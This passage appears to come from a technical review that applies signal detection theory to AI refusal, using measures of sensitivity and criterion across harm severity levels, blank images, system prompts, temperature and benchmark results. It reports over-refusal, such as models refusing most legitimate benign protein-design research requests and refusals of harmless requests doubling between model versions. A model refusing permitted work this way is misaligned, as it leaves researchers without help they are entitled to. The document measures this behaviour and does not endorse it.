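The area under the curve is Φ(d'/√2). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gives more evidence of harm than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area is 50% when d' is 0 and about 86% when d' is 1.54.

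The formulas break down when a model refuses every harmful request or no harmless ones, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests:

H = (refused harmful requests + 0.5) / (harmful requests + 1)

The same correction applies to F. Zhang and colleagues use it, as does Gondil, who calculates d' and c from models' predictions of their own refusals instead of the refusals themselves.

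The correction keeps d' finite but makes its maximum depend on the number of requests. A model that refuses 8 of 8 harmful requests and 0 of 20 harmless ones gets a d' of 3.6. A perfect record on the 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless OR-Bench requests that Zhang and colleagues used would give 6.5. Very high values of d' are therefore hard to compare across tests of different sizes.

### From two classes to graded doses

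With several doses, each dose can have its own d', measured from the refusal rate at zero dose. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, use this formula for people detecting faint visual patterns:

d'(x) = z(P(x)) − z(P(0))

P(x) is the refusal rate at dose x, and P(0) is the false-alarm rate. Solving for P(x) shows how sensitivity and criterion together produce the curve:

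P(x) = Φ(d'(x) − λ)

Here λ = −z(P(0)) is the criterion measured from the peak of the zero-dose distribution, which makes it the same quantity as k above.

The next table applies this to an invented model whose d' rises by 1 for every 20 points of harmful share. The first three rows differ only in the criterion and use the three false-alarm rates from Lesmes and colleagues' illustration of the idea. The last row doubles the sensitivity.

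| Model | Refusals at 0% harmful share | At 20% | At 40% | At 60% | Share at which refusal reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict about evidence (λ = 1.96) | 2.5% | 16.9% | 51.6% | 85.1% | 39% |
| Intermediate (λ = 1.28) | 10.0% | 38.9% | 76.4% | 95.7% | 26% |
| Quick to refuse (λ = 0.25) | 40.0% | 77.2% | 96.0% | 99.7% | 5% |
| Intermediate, double sensitivity | 10.0% | 76.4% | 99.7% | about 100% | 13% |

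The first three rows show the same curve shifted sideways. When d' rises linearly with the dose, d'(x) = sx, the formula becomes P(x) = Φ(s(x − λ/s)). Changing λ by Δλ shifts the curve by Δλ/s without changing its steepness. A larger s makes the curve steeper.

*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* reports an experiment that shows the sideways shift in people. Observers judged whether a blurred spot lay above or below a line, and in one condition they answered "up" whenever they were unsure. This moved the curve sideways without measurably changing its slope.

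A halfway threshold therefore doesn't measure a model's sensitivity. In the table, it ranges from 5% to 39% for models with identical sensitivity. Lesmes and colleagues instead report the dose at which d' reaches 1. In the table, that dose is 20% in all three rows. They point out that adaptive methods aimed at a single response rate never estimate the false-alarm rate, so these methods cannot remove the effect of the criterion. A refusal experiment therefore needs enough harmless requests at zero dose to estimate that rate.

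The formula can also be applied to the protein-design tasks of Weidener and colleagues, with the benign version as zero dose. These values use the log-linear correction and assume 235 responses at each level (47 tasks, five responses each):

| Model | Refusals of benign version | d' for borderline version | d' for dual-use version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 1.79 | 3.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 1.96 | 2.75 |
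| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 1.03 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | −0.15 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Grok 4.20 refuses less often than Claude Opus 4.7 at every level, yet its refusals better distinguish borderline targets from benign ones. Both Claude models refused every dual-use request, so the correction limits their d' and makes the dual-use comparison less certain. All the requests had a legitimate research purpose, so d' here measures how closely refusals follow the danger of the target, not whether the model was right to refuse.

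### Slope and crossing point in practice

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues use a graded scale to study when models act. Their work is not directly about refusal, although they note that an overly cautious criterion leads models to refuse harmless requests. They asked 44 open models 1,880 yes-or-no questions about whether using a tool would be wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously humid one. They used a fixed rule to score each action from −3 to +3 according to how much closer it would bring the situation to normal. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of "Yes" answers, and treat its slope as the counterpart of d' and the score at which it crosses 50% as the counterpart of c.

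The second pairing is only approximate. Among the 21 models with well-measured crossing points, the crossing point correlated almost perfectly with c divided by d' (r = 0.999), so it depends on sensitivity as well as the criterion. In the table of invented models, doubling the sensitivity halves the dose at which refusal reaches 50%, from 26% to 13%, even though the false-alarm rate stays at 10%. A curve that crosses 50% earlier may therefore reflect a lower criterion or a higher sensitivity, and its steepness and floor help distinguish the two.

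Dong and colleagues also found that the models reacted to whether an action would help, but barely to how much. The rate of "Yes" answers jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. A step function predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did. In nine of the 21 models, the rate never reached 50%, so the point where it crossed 50% came from the fitted curve, not the data. Refusal curves could have the same problem if a model reacts to whether harm is present but not to how much there is.

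Dong and colleagues also tested whether the crossing point and the slope can change separately. They added a fixed vector to the internal activations of four models to make them more willing to act, then trained each original model to imitate its altered copy. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from +2.33 to −2.11, while the slope changed only from 0.47 to 0.55. The slope did not change significantly in any of the four models. When they reversed the questions so that "No" meant acting, most of the shift reversed too, so much of it was a preference for the word "Yes". Training on the correct answers instead raised the slopes by about 0.5 to 1.2 and brought the crossing points close to zero.

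### What a blank image does

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open vision-language models from nine families. Five have a reasoning mode, which the researchers tested both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each model received the OR-Bench requests both as text alone and with a white image of 1,024 by 768 pixels. None of the requests mentioned an image. The models always picked the most probable next token, and a judge model counted direct and indirect refusals.

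The blank image clearly changed the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, meaning that the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Ten settings became stricter and seven looser. The largest changes were a fall in c of 0.76, in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, and a rise of 0.95, in MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning on. Sensitivity showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. These four settings show how different the patterns can be:

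| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% → 74.1% | 90.1% → 96.8% | −0.52 → −1.25 | 1.53 → 1.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5% → 15.6% | 76.9% → 92.5% | 0.48 → −0.21 | 2.42 → 2.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 20.9% → 4.8% | 61.8% → 29.3% | 0.25 → 1.10 | 1.11 → 1.12 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 23.8% | 0.92 → 1.21 | 1.76 → 1.01 |

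The values for Qwen3-VL-2B differ slightly from the earlier calculation because they include the log-linear correction. In the Gemma and LLaVA models, the criterion shifted greatly in opposite directions, while sensitivity stayed about the same. Pixtral mainly lost sensitivity, refusing half as many harmful requests as before but about as many harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a large drop in refusals for both LLaVA and Pixtral, and could not have distinguished LLaVA's change in criterion from Pixtral's loss of sensitivity.

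In a second check, which did not rely on signal detection theory, Zhang and colleagues counted how many requests in each set switched from answer to refusal and how many switched the other way. Both sets changed clearly in 14 settings, and in all 14 they moved in the same direction, as a shift in the criterion predicts. Labels from a second judge model agreed with the first judge's on 95.3% of answers. With the second judge's labels, 18 settings changed clearly, and the 16 that were clear under both judges changed in the same direction under both.

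The content of the image mattered little. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image correlated at 0.97 with the shift from one everyday photograph and at 0.93 with that from a set of 20 photographs. Changing the image size or using groups of four images never reversed the direction of the shift in the 15 settings where Zhang and colleagues could compare the results with a clear original shift.

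An image also makes the input longer, so they tested neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. In nine of those 15 settings, the filler moved the criterion far less than the image did, and in two it moved the criterion in the opposite direction. In the remaining four, it had at least as much effect as the image, so length could explain the result there. Filler had an especially strong effect on Gemma-3-12B, whose refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 29.6% in a separate run with a longer passage. An experiment that adds harmless text to a harmful request should therefore measure its zero-dose refusal rate on inputs of the same length.

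Zhang and colleagues also looked for the point at which the image takes effect. These models process text from left to right, so an image placed after a request cannot change how the model has already processed the request's words. The criterion still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings that used this order. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they calculated the average change the image caused in the model's internal state at the last input token. Adding this change to the internal state for 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it when the same requests came with an image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. These results suggest that the image affects the final decision rather than the reading of the request, but Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether it also changes the model's judgement of harm.

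They present their results as a refutation of an earlier study of ten open models, which concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text and not on the image. Calling this a refutation seems too strong, because text remains the larger influence. The blank image moved c by 0.42 on average, whereas the difference between harmful and harmless text produced a d' of 0.94 to 2.54. Still, the image has too large an effect to leave it out of a safety test. The results cover only open models without external filters. Nobody knows why some became stricter and others looser, and the judge did not check whether answers to harmful requests contained anything harmful.

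### What a system prompt does

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests with different system prompts. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the highest-ranking instructions, ignoring instructions inside quoted text, offering safe alternatives, and treating harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when to apply it, and the most detailed ones also included instructions for when the model was unsure. They worded each version in three ways, for a total of 72 system prompts.

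The choice of family mattered more for the criterion than for sensitivity. Gupta and Tanwisuth report a partial eta squared of 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d'. This is the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. Average c fell from 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering to 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. Greater clarity also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

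The type of prompt affects the criterion c more than twice as much as it affects d', measured by how far each effect moves the z-scores of the two refusal rates. The averages for c vary by 0.25, which moves both z-scores by 0.25. The averages for d' vary by 0.21, from 2.25 with evidence prompts to 2.46 with answering prompts, but this moves each z-score by only about 0.10.

The effect is still modest in practice. At a d' of 2.36, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. The models differed much more than the prompts did, with a partial eta squared above 0.9 for both measures.

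There is less evidence on the best-known models. Ten open models answered 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. Their d' values, between 2.88 and 4.08, are not comparable with those of the open models, which were also tested on HarmBench. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis using the same 28 requests for all 13 models, though only eight of those requests were harmful. Prompt family again explained more of the variation in c (0.215) than in d' (0.060).

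The labels are another weakness. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was given only the response, not the request, to keep it from inferring which behaviour the system prompt was meant to produce. One person labelled 105 responses from the three proprietary models and agreed with the final automated label on 68.6% of them. Agreement was high for refusals (18 of 21) but very low for safe alternatives (5 of 27), six of which had been automatically labelled as refusals.

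The analysis also counts every response other than a refusal as compliance. If a prompt leads a model to ask a question instead of refusing a harmful request, the model's hit rate falls even though it has not helped with anything harmful. Prompts in the clarification family raised the share of clarifying responses from 32.3% to 47.4%, which may partly explain their comparatively low d' of 2.28.

### What temperature does

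Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it more likely to pick others. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature works like a criterion. Cacioli asked three small models factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

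Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.071 to 0.146 and also raised c. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the area went from 0.738 to 0.809 and c from −2.85 to −2.07. The area grew because the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved further apart. This does not reflect greater knowledge, since accuracy fell at high temperatures. Temperature also changes the answers that the model is judging, whereas an experimenter who persuades a person to report more signals leaves the signals unchanged.

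Cacioli did not study refusal, where temperature could have the opposite effect on sensitivity. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses or answers, and the model refuses one harmless request with 10% probability and one harmful request with 90% probability. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds, which changes the probabilities to 25% and 75%. As a result, d' falls from 2.56 to 1.35, while c stays at 0. If the two probabilities are not equally far from 50%, c changes too. A study that compares refusal between models should use the same temperature for all of them, or at least report it.

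### When the assumptions fail

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d' changes with the criterion if this assumption is wrong, and that a single hit rate and false-alarm rate cannot test it. Testing it requires several points on the same ROC curve. If we plot z(H) against z(F), the points should lie on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for harmless requests divided by that for harmful ones. Equal variances give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes between 0.54 and 0.84 in the models' factual answers at a temperature of 1, so the assumption failed there.

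The equal-variance assumption matters for Qwen3-VL-2B. The blank image raised z(H) by 0.565 and z(F) by 0.899, so the line through the points with and without the image has a slope of 0.63. If the standard deviation of the evidence is about 1.6 times as large for harmful requests as for harmless ones, both points lie on the same ROC curve. The image would then have changed only the criterion, and the apparent loss of sensitivity would be an error of the equal-variance formula. Two points can't test this explanation, because a line can be drawn through any two points. For Pixtral, no choice of variances would explain away the loss of sensitivity, since its hit rate halved while its false-alarm rate hardly changed.

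Researchers could test the equal-variance assumption by giving one model several system prompts that differ only in how readily they tell it to refuse. The log-odds that the model opens with a refusal would also work as a graded measure of evidence. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculate their ROC curves from the average d' and assume equal variances, so the curves don't test the assumption.

The criterion may also vary from one request to the next. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* shows that this variation lowers the estimated sensitivity, much as pooling prompts with different thresholds flattens a curve. If the criterion varies with standard deviation σ, the measured d' is the true d' divided by √(1 + σ²). For example, a true d' of 2 is measured as 1.41 when σ is 1. Pooling refusals across system prompts, or across topics that a model treats with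 different levels of caution, can therefore make the model look less sensitive than it is under any single prompt or topic.

Another assumption is that every request is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, which gives a d' of 3.70. If 5% of the requests labelled harmless are actually harmful, the measured false-alarm rate rises to 6.7% and d' falls to 3.15. Mislabelling lowers d' the most for the best models, because their false-alarm rates are so low that a few mislabelled requests can account for most of the measured rate. Many requests are also neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, and calculating a d' for each level of severity describes them better than sorting them into two classes.

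Finally, d' depends on the choice of requests. If a model refuses 2% of one harmless set and 20% of another, its d' is 1.2 higher on the first, given the same harmful requests. OR-Bench's Hard-1K consists of requests that earlier models refused, so it should give lower values than a set of ordinary questions. The criterion, c, also depends on the requests. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between the crossing points from their tool questions and c on a separate test of when models should call software tools. Both d' and c are most useful for comparing models, or conditions for one model, on identical requests.

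## Refusal as requests become more serious

To use severity as the dose, a researcher needs requests sorted from harmless to dangerous. Harm has no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose how to sort them.

### Assigning severity levels

The simplest way to vary the seriousness of requests is to write them at several levels, as Gondil did. But the levels then depend on one person's judgement, which may not match how models behave. For example, models refused almost none of the requests that Gondil labelled "borderline".

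Weidener and colleagues relied on official lists instead. In RefusalBench, a pathogen's protein is borderline if laboratories must handle the organism at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, or if the World Health Organization lists it as a priority pathogen. It is dual-use if the organism requires biosafety level 4 or is on the US list of controlled agents, or if the protein database marks the protein as a toxin. Anyone who applies these rules gets the same tiers. But the tiers depend on the organism or protein, not on the request. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which a researcher looking for an antidote might also want.

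A third option is to have several people rate every request, say from 1 to 7, and average the ratings. The average depends less on any one person's judgment, and the spread of ratings shows where raters disagree. Models can rate requests too. Gondil asked each model to rate the harm of every request from 1 to 5, so a researcher could plot a model's refusals against its own ratings.

All three methods give an ordinal scale, which orders the levels but doesn't measure the distances between them (averaged ratings give distances only if raters treat every step as equal). Such a scale supports any statement that stays true however the levels are spaced. For example, one model may refuse more than another at level 4, or a curve may cross 50% between levels 3 and 4. The d' between two levels doesn't depend on the spacing either, because it uses only the refusal rates, but a slope does. Between Gondil's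 levels 3 and 4, refusal rises from 0.3% to 57%, an increase of 6.1 in log-odds. The slope is 6.1 if the levels are one unit apart and 2.0 if they are three units apart, and nothing in the data favours either spacing.

Paired comparisons can supply distances. Raters see two requests at a time and choose the more harmful one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to analyse such choices, gives each request a severity s such that

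P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

Two requests are one unit apart if raters judge the higher one more severe 73% of the time, and two units apart if they do so 88% of the time. This makes the scale testable. If raters judge B more severe than A 73% of the time and C more severe than B 73% of the time, they should judge C more severe than A about 88% of the time. If they don't, a single scale can't represent severity.

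When raters always agree which of two requests is more serious, the comparison shows their order but not how far apart they are, so the set needs many requests of similar severity to connect the extremes. Even then, the unit measures perceived severity rather than harm. Neither Gondil nor Weidener and colleagues used paired comparisons, so their results support only rankings.

### Five levels of harm

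Gondil's set has 100 requests at level 3 and 50 at each of the other levels, spread evenly over ten topics. Each request has an original wording and two paraphrases. GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first predicted whether they would refuse and then answered the same request in a new conversation. The main analysis counts partial refusals as refusals.

The refusal rate rises from 0.3% for "borderline" requests (level 3) to 57% for "likely harmful" ones, so the 50% point lies between these two levels. Gondil does not say which model or models these rates describe, and the models probably differ. GPT-5.2 refused some wordings of a request and answered others for 75 of the 300 requests. If it had refused only 0.3% of the time at level 3, nearly all of those 75 requests would have to come from the other levels, which include just 100 requests labelled likely or clearly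 harmful.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is hard to interpret for another reason. The level 5 requests come from AdvBench, so their source and style change along with their severity. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on similar requests.

In the study's analysis, the signal is a model's actual refusal and the report is its earlier prediction. The d' values, from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Sonnet 4, therefore measure how well each model predicted its own refusals, not how well those refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused every gardening question and answered every weapons question would score very well if it predicted this correctly. The criterion also describes predictions, so Llama's value of −0.86 means that it predicted refusal too readily, not that it refused too readily.

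Under strict scoring, which counts only full refusals, GPT-5.2's prediction accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's, which barely changes (80.0% to 79.7%). The predictions are the same under both scoring rules, so accuracy can change only where a response's label changes. At least 32% of GPT-5.2's responses must therefore have been partial refusals. Strict scoring would lower its overall refusal rate by at least 32 points, and its dose-response curve would also drop.

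### Requests refused about half the time

Gondil reports that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models either almost always answer a request or almost always refuse it, with sharp transitions between the two.

The design made any other finding almost impossible. With three wordings answered once each, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A request that a model refuses half the time could therefore never show a rate of 50%. It would give a mixed result three times in four and a unanimous one otherwise. GPT-5.2 had 75 mixed requests, which is the number expected if it had a 50% chance of refusing each wording of 100 of the 300 requests and responded consistently to each of the other 200. The same number would also appear if GPT-5.2 always refused some wordings of those 75 requests and always answered the rest.

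The one exception Gondil reports is a question about explosives, on which Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 50% of the time. A 50% rate is only possible with an even number of responses, so this request cannot have had exactly three. The paper also lists 900 responses for each of three models and 1,070 for Llama, which adds up to 3,770, but gives the total as 3,754. The difference of 16 is too small to affect the main results, but the number of responses per request evidently varied.

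In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds, so the study could detect intermediate refusal rates. An average of 4.8% of requests had a refusal rate between 25% and 75% when partial answers counted as refusals, and 5.3% did when they counted as compliance. The share between 40% and 60% cannot be larger, so these results fit Gondil's conclusion.

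Larsen's requests were all harmful, however, and middling refusal rates should be more common among borderline requests. The exceptions in Larsen's results fit this expectation. When responses were sorted into three categories, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable for Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses fell into the same category. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. Reproducing a text is less obviously harmful, so Larsen suggests that instability is concentrated where the boundary of harm is unclear.

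The judge can also create or hide intermediate refusal rates. Larsen found nine requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses but the judge did not give them all the same label. In Jordan's repeat tests, the share of prompts with mixed results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how disputed labels are treated.

To settle the matter, a researcher would have to sample every wording many times at a fixed temperature. With 20 responses per wording, the measured refusal rate has a 74% chance of falling between 40% and 60% if the true rate is 50%, but it also has a 23% chance if the true rate is 30%. With 100 responses, those chances are 96% and 2%. A sensible plan is to collect 20 responses to each of the 900 wordings, or 18,000 per model, and then 80 more for each wording with mixed results. Fewer responses are enough to find out whether a model usually refuses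 a request. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, the majority of ten responses matched the majority of all 20 for 97.8% of the requests.

### Biology requests in RefusalBench

Across the three tiers of RefusalBench, overall refusal rates run from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. (One sentence in the paper gives the range as 0.6% to 94.9%, but the abstract and the table of results agree on the other figures.) Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 separate requests that any well-behaved model should refuse. Each asks for practical help towards an openly harmful goal, with no medical or defensive purpose. Adding this set as a fourth level gives the following refusal rates:

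| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Should-refuse set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Nemotron refuse few requests that have a legitimate purpose, no matter how dangerous the target is, but they refuse most openly harmful ones. Grok's refusals start to rise much earlier.

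Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for benign ones. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, at 0.787, and Kimi K2.6 has only 0.038 despite refusing the most. J depends heavily on the choice of harmful requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is 0.132 with the dual-use requests and 0.922 with the should-refuse set.

J is easy to interpret, but it depends on both sensitivity and the criterion. Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher d' than Grok for separating dual-use from benign targets (3.29 against 2.75), but a lower J, at 0.667. In the equal-variance model, J is highest for a given d' when the criterion c is 0. A d' of 3.29 would then give a J of 0.90, but Opus 4.6 leans towards refusing, and its refusals of benign requests lower its J.

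Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, J fell to 0.234 because refusals of benign requests more than doubled. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, not a safety improvement. The added refusals clearly hinder researchers. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and should-refuse request, so the test could not have shown an improvement at those levels.

Severity in RefusalBench depends on both the target and the task. Weidener and colleagues ranked eight types of task in advance by how directly someone could act on the output. For benign targets, the Anthropic models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 84% of those to design an enzyme and all of those to make a protein more stable (only three tasks were of this last type). The rank correlation, which suits an ordinal scale, between the advance ranking and the ranking by refusal rate is 0.88 when calculated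 from the published rates, but the paper reports 0.976.

### When refusal falls as severity rises

GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign requests and 51.9% of borderline ones, or about 136 and 122 of 235 responses. This dip could be due to chance. Even if all the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.6 points, and the dip is only 6. Each prompt also contributes five responses, so the dip could come from just three tasks that GPT-5.5 always refused in the benign version and always answered in the borderline one. It is therefore weak evidence that refusals don't follow risk, which is how Weidener and colleagues interpret it. They trace the dip to four of the eight task types.

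*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an even smaller test. OLMo-3, an open model, refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of harmful requests at four increasing levels of severity. One refusal in six requests gives 17%, so the rises and falls could come from as few as two refusals. The results do show that OLMo-3 rarely refuses such requests at any level.

The tiers may also be in the wrong order for some requests. A protein that binds to a human target acts on the human body, while one that binds to a tuberculosis protein acts on the bacterium. A model that refused based on possible effects on people might refuse the "benign" version more often. Its curve would then dip, even though its refusals consistently increased with those possible effects. Experts who don't know the tiers could test this by rating the full requests.

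Wording is another possible cause. In the sample that Weidener and colleagues print, the benign version is a request for a protocol, while the dual-use version is a request for an outline of a methodology. The two versions also specify different software and binding strengths. Small differences like these could affect the results when each version has only one wording.

Changes in the mix of topics between severity levels can distort the overall refusal curve, even if refusal rises with severity within every topic. Suppose a model's refusal rate rises from 60% to 80% for weapons and from 5% to 20% for fraud between a lower and a higher severity level. If weapons make up 80% of requests at the lower level and 20% at the higher one, with fraud making up the rest, overall refusal falls from 49% to 32%. RefusalBench avoids this problem by using the same 47 tasks in every tier, and Gondil avoids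 it by balancing topics within each level.

GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate falls much more, from 42.1% on dual-use requests to 10.7% on the should-refuse set. Three judge models labelled the dual-use responses, but the should-refuse responses were labelled by a search for refusal phrases, which could miss indirect refusals. Even counting only direct refusals, the model refused 27.2% of dual-use requests, so the change in scoring probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The should-refuse requests also use different templates, so wording is another possible cause.

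Finally, refusal can fall because a model gives another cautious response, such as a partial answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of dual-use requests, but it answered only 16.2% in full and gave partial answers to 64.3%. If partial answers replace refusals at some level of seriousness, the refusal curve dips without any increase in full answers.

### Refusal rates of recent models

AI developers usually summarise refusal with two numbers, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. The number for harmful requests often counts safe answers as well as refusals. OpenAI's standard tests, for example, check whether the model avoided unsafe output and whether it complied with benign requests, so a safe, helpful answer to a harmful request counts as a success.

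By these standards, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. For its tests of attempts to bypass the models' cybersecurity restrictions, OpenAI gives actual refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. This increase alone could reflect either higher sensitivity or a lower criterion. For example, if Sol refused 5% of comparable harmless requests, a lower criterion could explain the whole increase only if Astra refused about 31% of them. Refusal rates for harmless requests in the same cybersecurity setting would show whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed.

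On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. A lower criterion for refusal would produce this pattern, although sensitivity may also have changed. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models.

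The refusal rate for harmless requests depends heavily on which ones the tester chooses. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the testing company Vals AI saw the model refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Both results can be true because the tests cover different topics and Fable 5 has classifiers that block requests in those two fields. Anthropic says the safeguards of the model's successor, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

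Jordan's tests from August 2026 allow a comparison of three companies on the same prompts. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves, while Opus 5 has a second column that adds requests blocked by Anthropic's classifier:

| Requests (number) | Opus 5, model only | Opus 5 with classifier | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
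| PHTest, harmless (2,027) | 1.5% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| PHTest, controversial (1,149) | 3.0% | 15.4% | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless (100) | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful (97) | 71.1% | 89.7% | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| HarmBench, harmful (191) | 59.7% | 94.3% | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful (313) | 80.8% | 97.1% | 82.1% | 97.4% |

Opus 5 itself refuses far fewer HarmBench requests than StrongREJECT requests, but the classifier stops another 34.6% of the HarmBench requests, which nearly closes the gap. For all three models, requests that were neither refused nor stopped did not necessarily produce harmful output, since some received only partial answers and the judges disagreed about the responses to others.

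A refusal rate for harmless requests and one for harmful requests are enough to calculate d' and c for those two sets, but not to locate the threshold, measure the slope or detect a dip in the curve between them. In RefusalBench, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same refusal rates at the ends, 3.0% and 3.8% for benign requests and 100% and 96% for the should-refuse set. For borderline targets, Grok refuses 54.0% and Gemini refuses 2.6%.

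A third level helps show where refusals increase, even without a proper scale. The three models refused only 3.0% to 8.4% of PHTest's controversial prompts, or 15.4% for Opus 5 with its classifier, so most of the rise in refusal rates occurs between controversial and harmful prompts. However, the harmful prompts come from other collections, so part of the rise may reflect differences in topic and wording.

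## Refusal as harmful text takes up more of the input

A harmless request can come with harmful text. A user might ask for a translation of a hateful leaflet, or for a summary of a forum thread that contains threats. A researcher can keep the request fixed and vary the dose, which is the share of the text that is harmful.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues had an uncensored model write 2,500 passages in ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, flagged 1,357 of them. Two annotators checked 400 of the flagged passages and judged all of them harmful.

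Nine models received every passage with each of nine tasks, giving 12,213 responses per model. Three tasks mostly use the user's text (translating, polishing and summarising it). Three combine it with the model's knowledge (extending it, explaining it and turning it into a story). The last three, such as writing new posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group, rely more on the model's knowledge.

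The study measured harmful output, not refusal. On average across the models, the Moderation API labelled 51.2% of responses to the translation task harmful, compared with 40.0% for summaries and 7.1% for posts on the same topic. A passage of graphic violence led to harmful output in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, while a hateful passage did so in 0.9.

### From 10% to 100% harmful

Chu and colleagues shortened the 94 hate passages to about 100 tokens each for the share experiment, which used ten-segment inputs. At a harmful share of 30%, for example, an input begins with three copies of one hate passage, followed by seven harmless segments from news sites. Human annotators labelled the responses because automatic classifiers proved unreliable when the mix of text changed.

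Only six of the nine models took part. The table shows their results for translation, next to every model's average from the main experiment:

| Model | Harmful output, average of nine tasks | Change in harmful output as the share rises from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% | Almost none |
| Qwen3 | 43.8% | Not tested |
| Vicuna | 43.2% | Lower at small shares |
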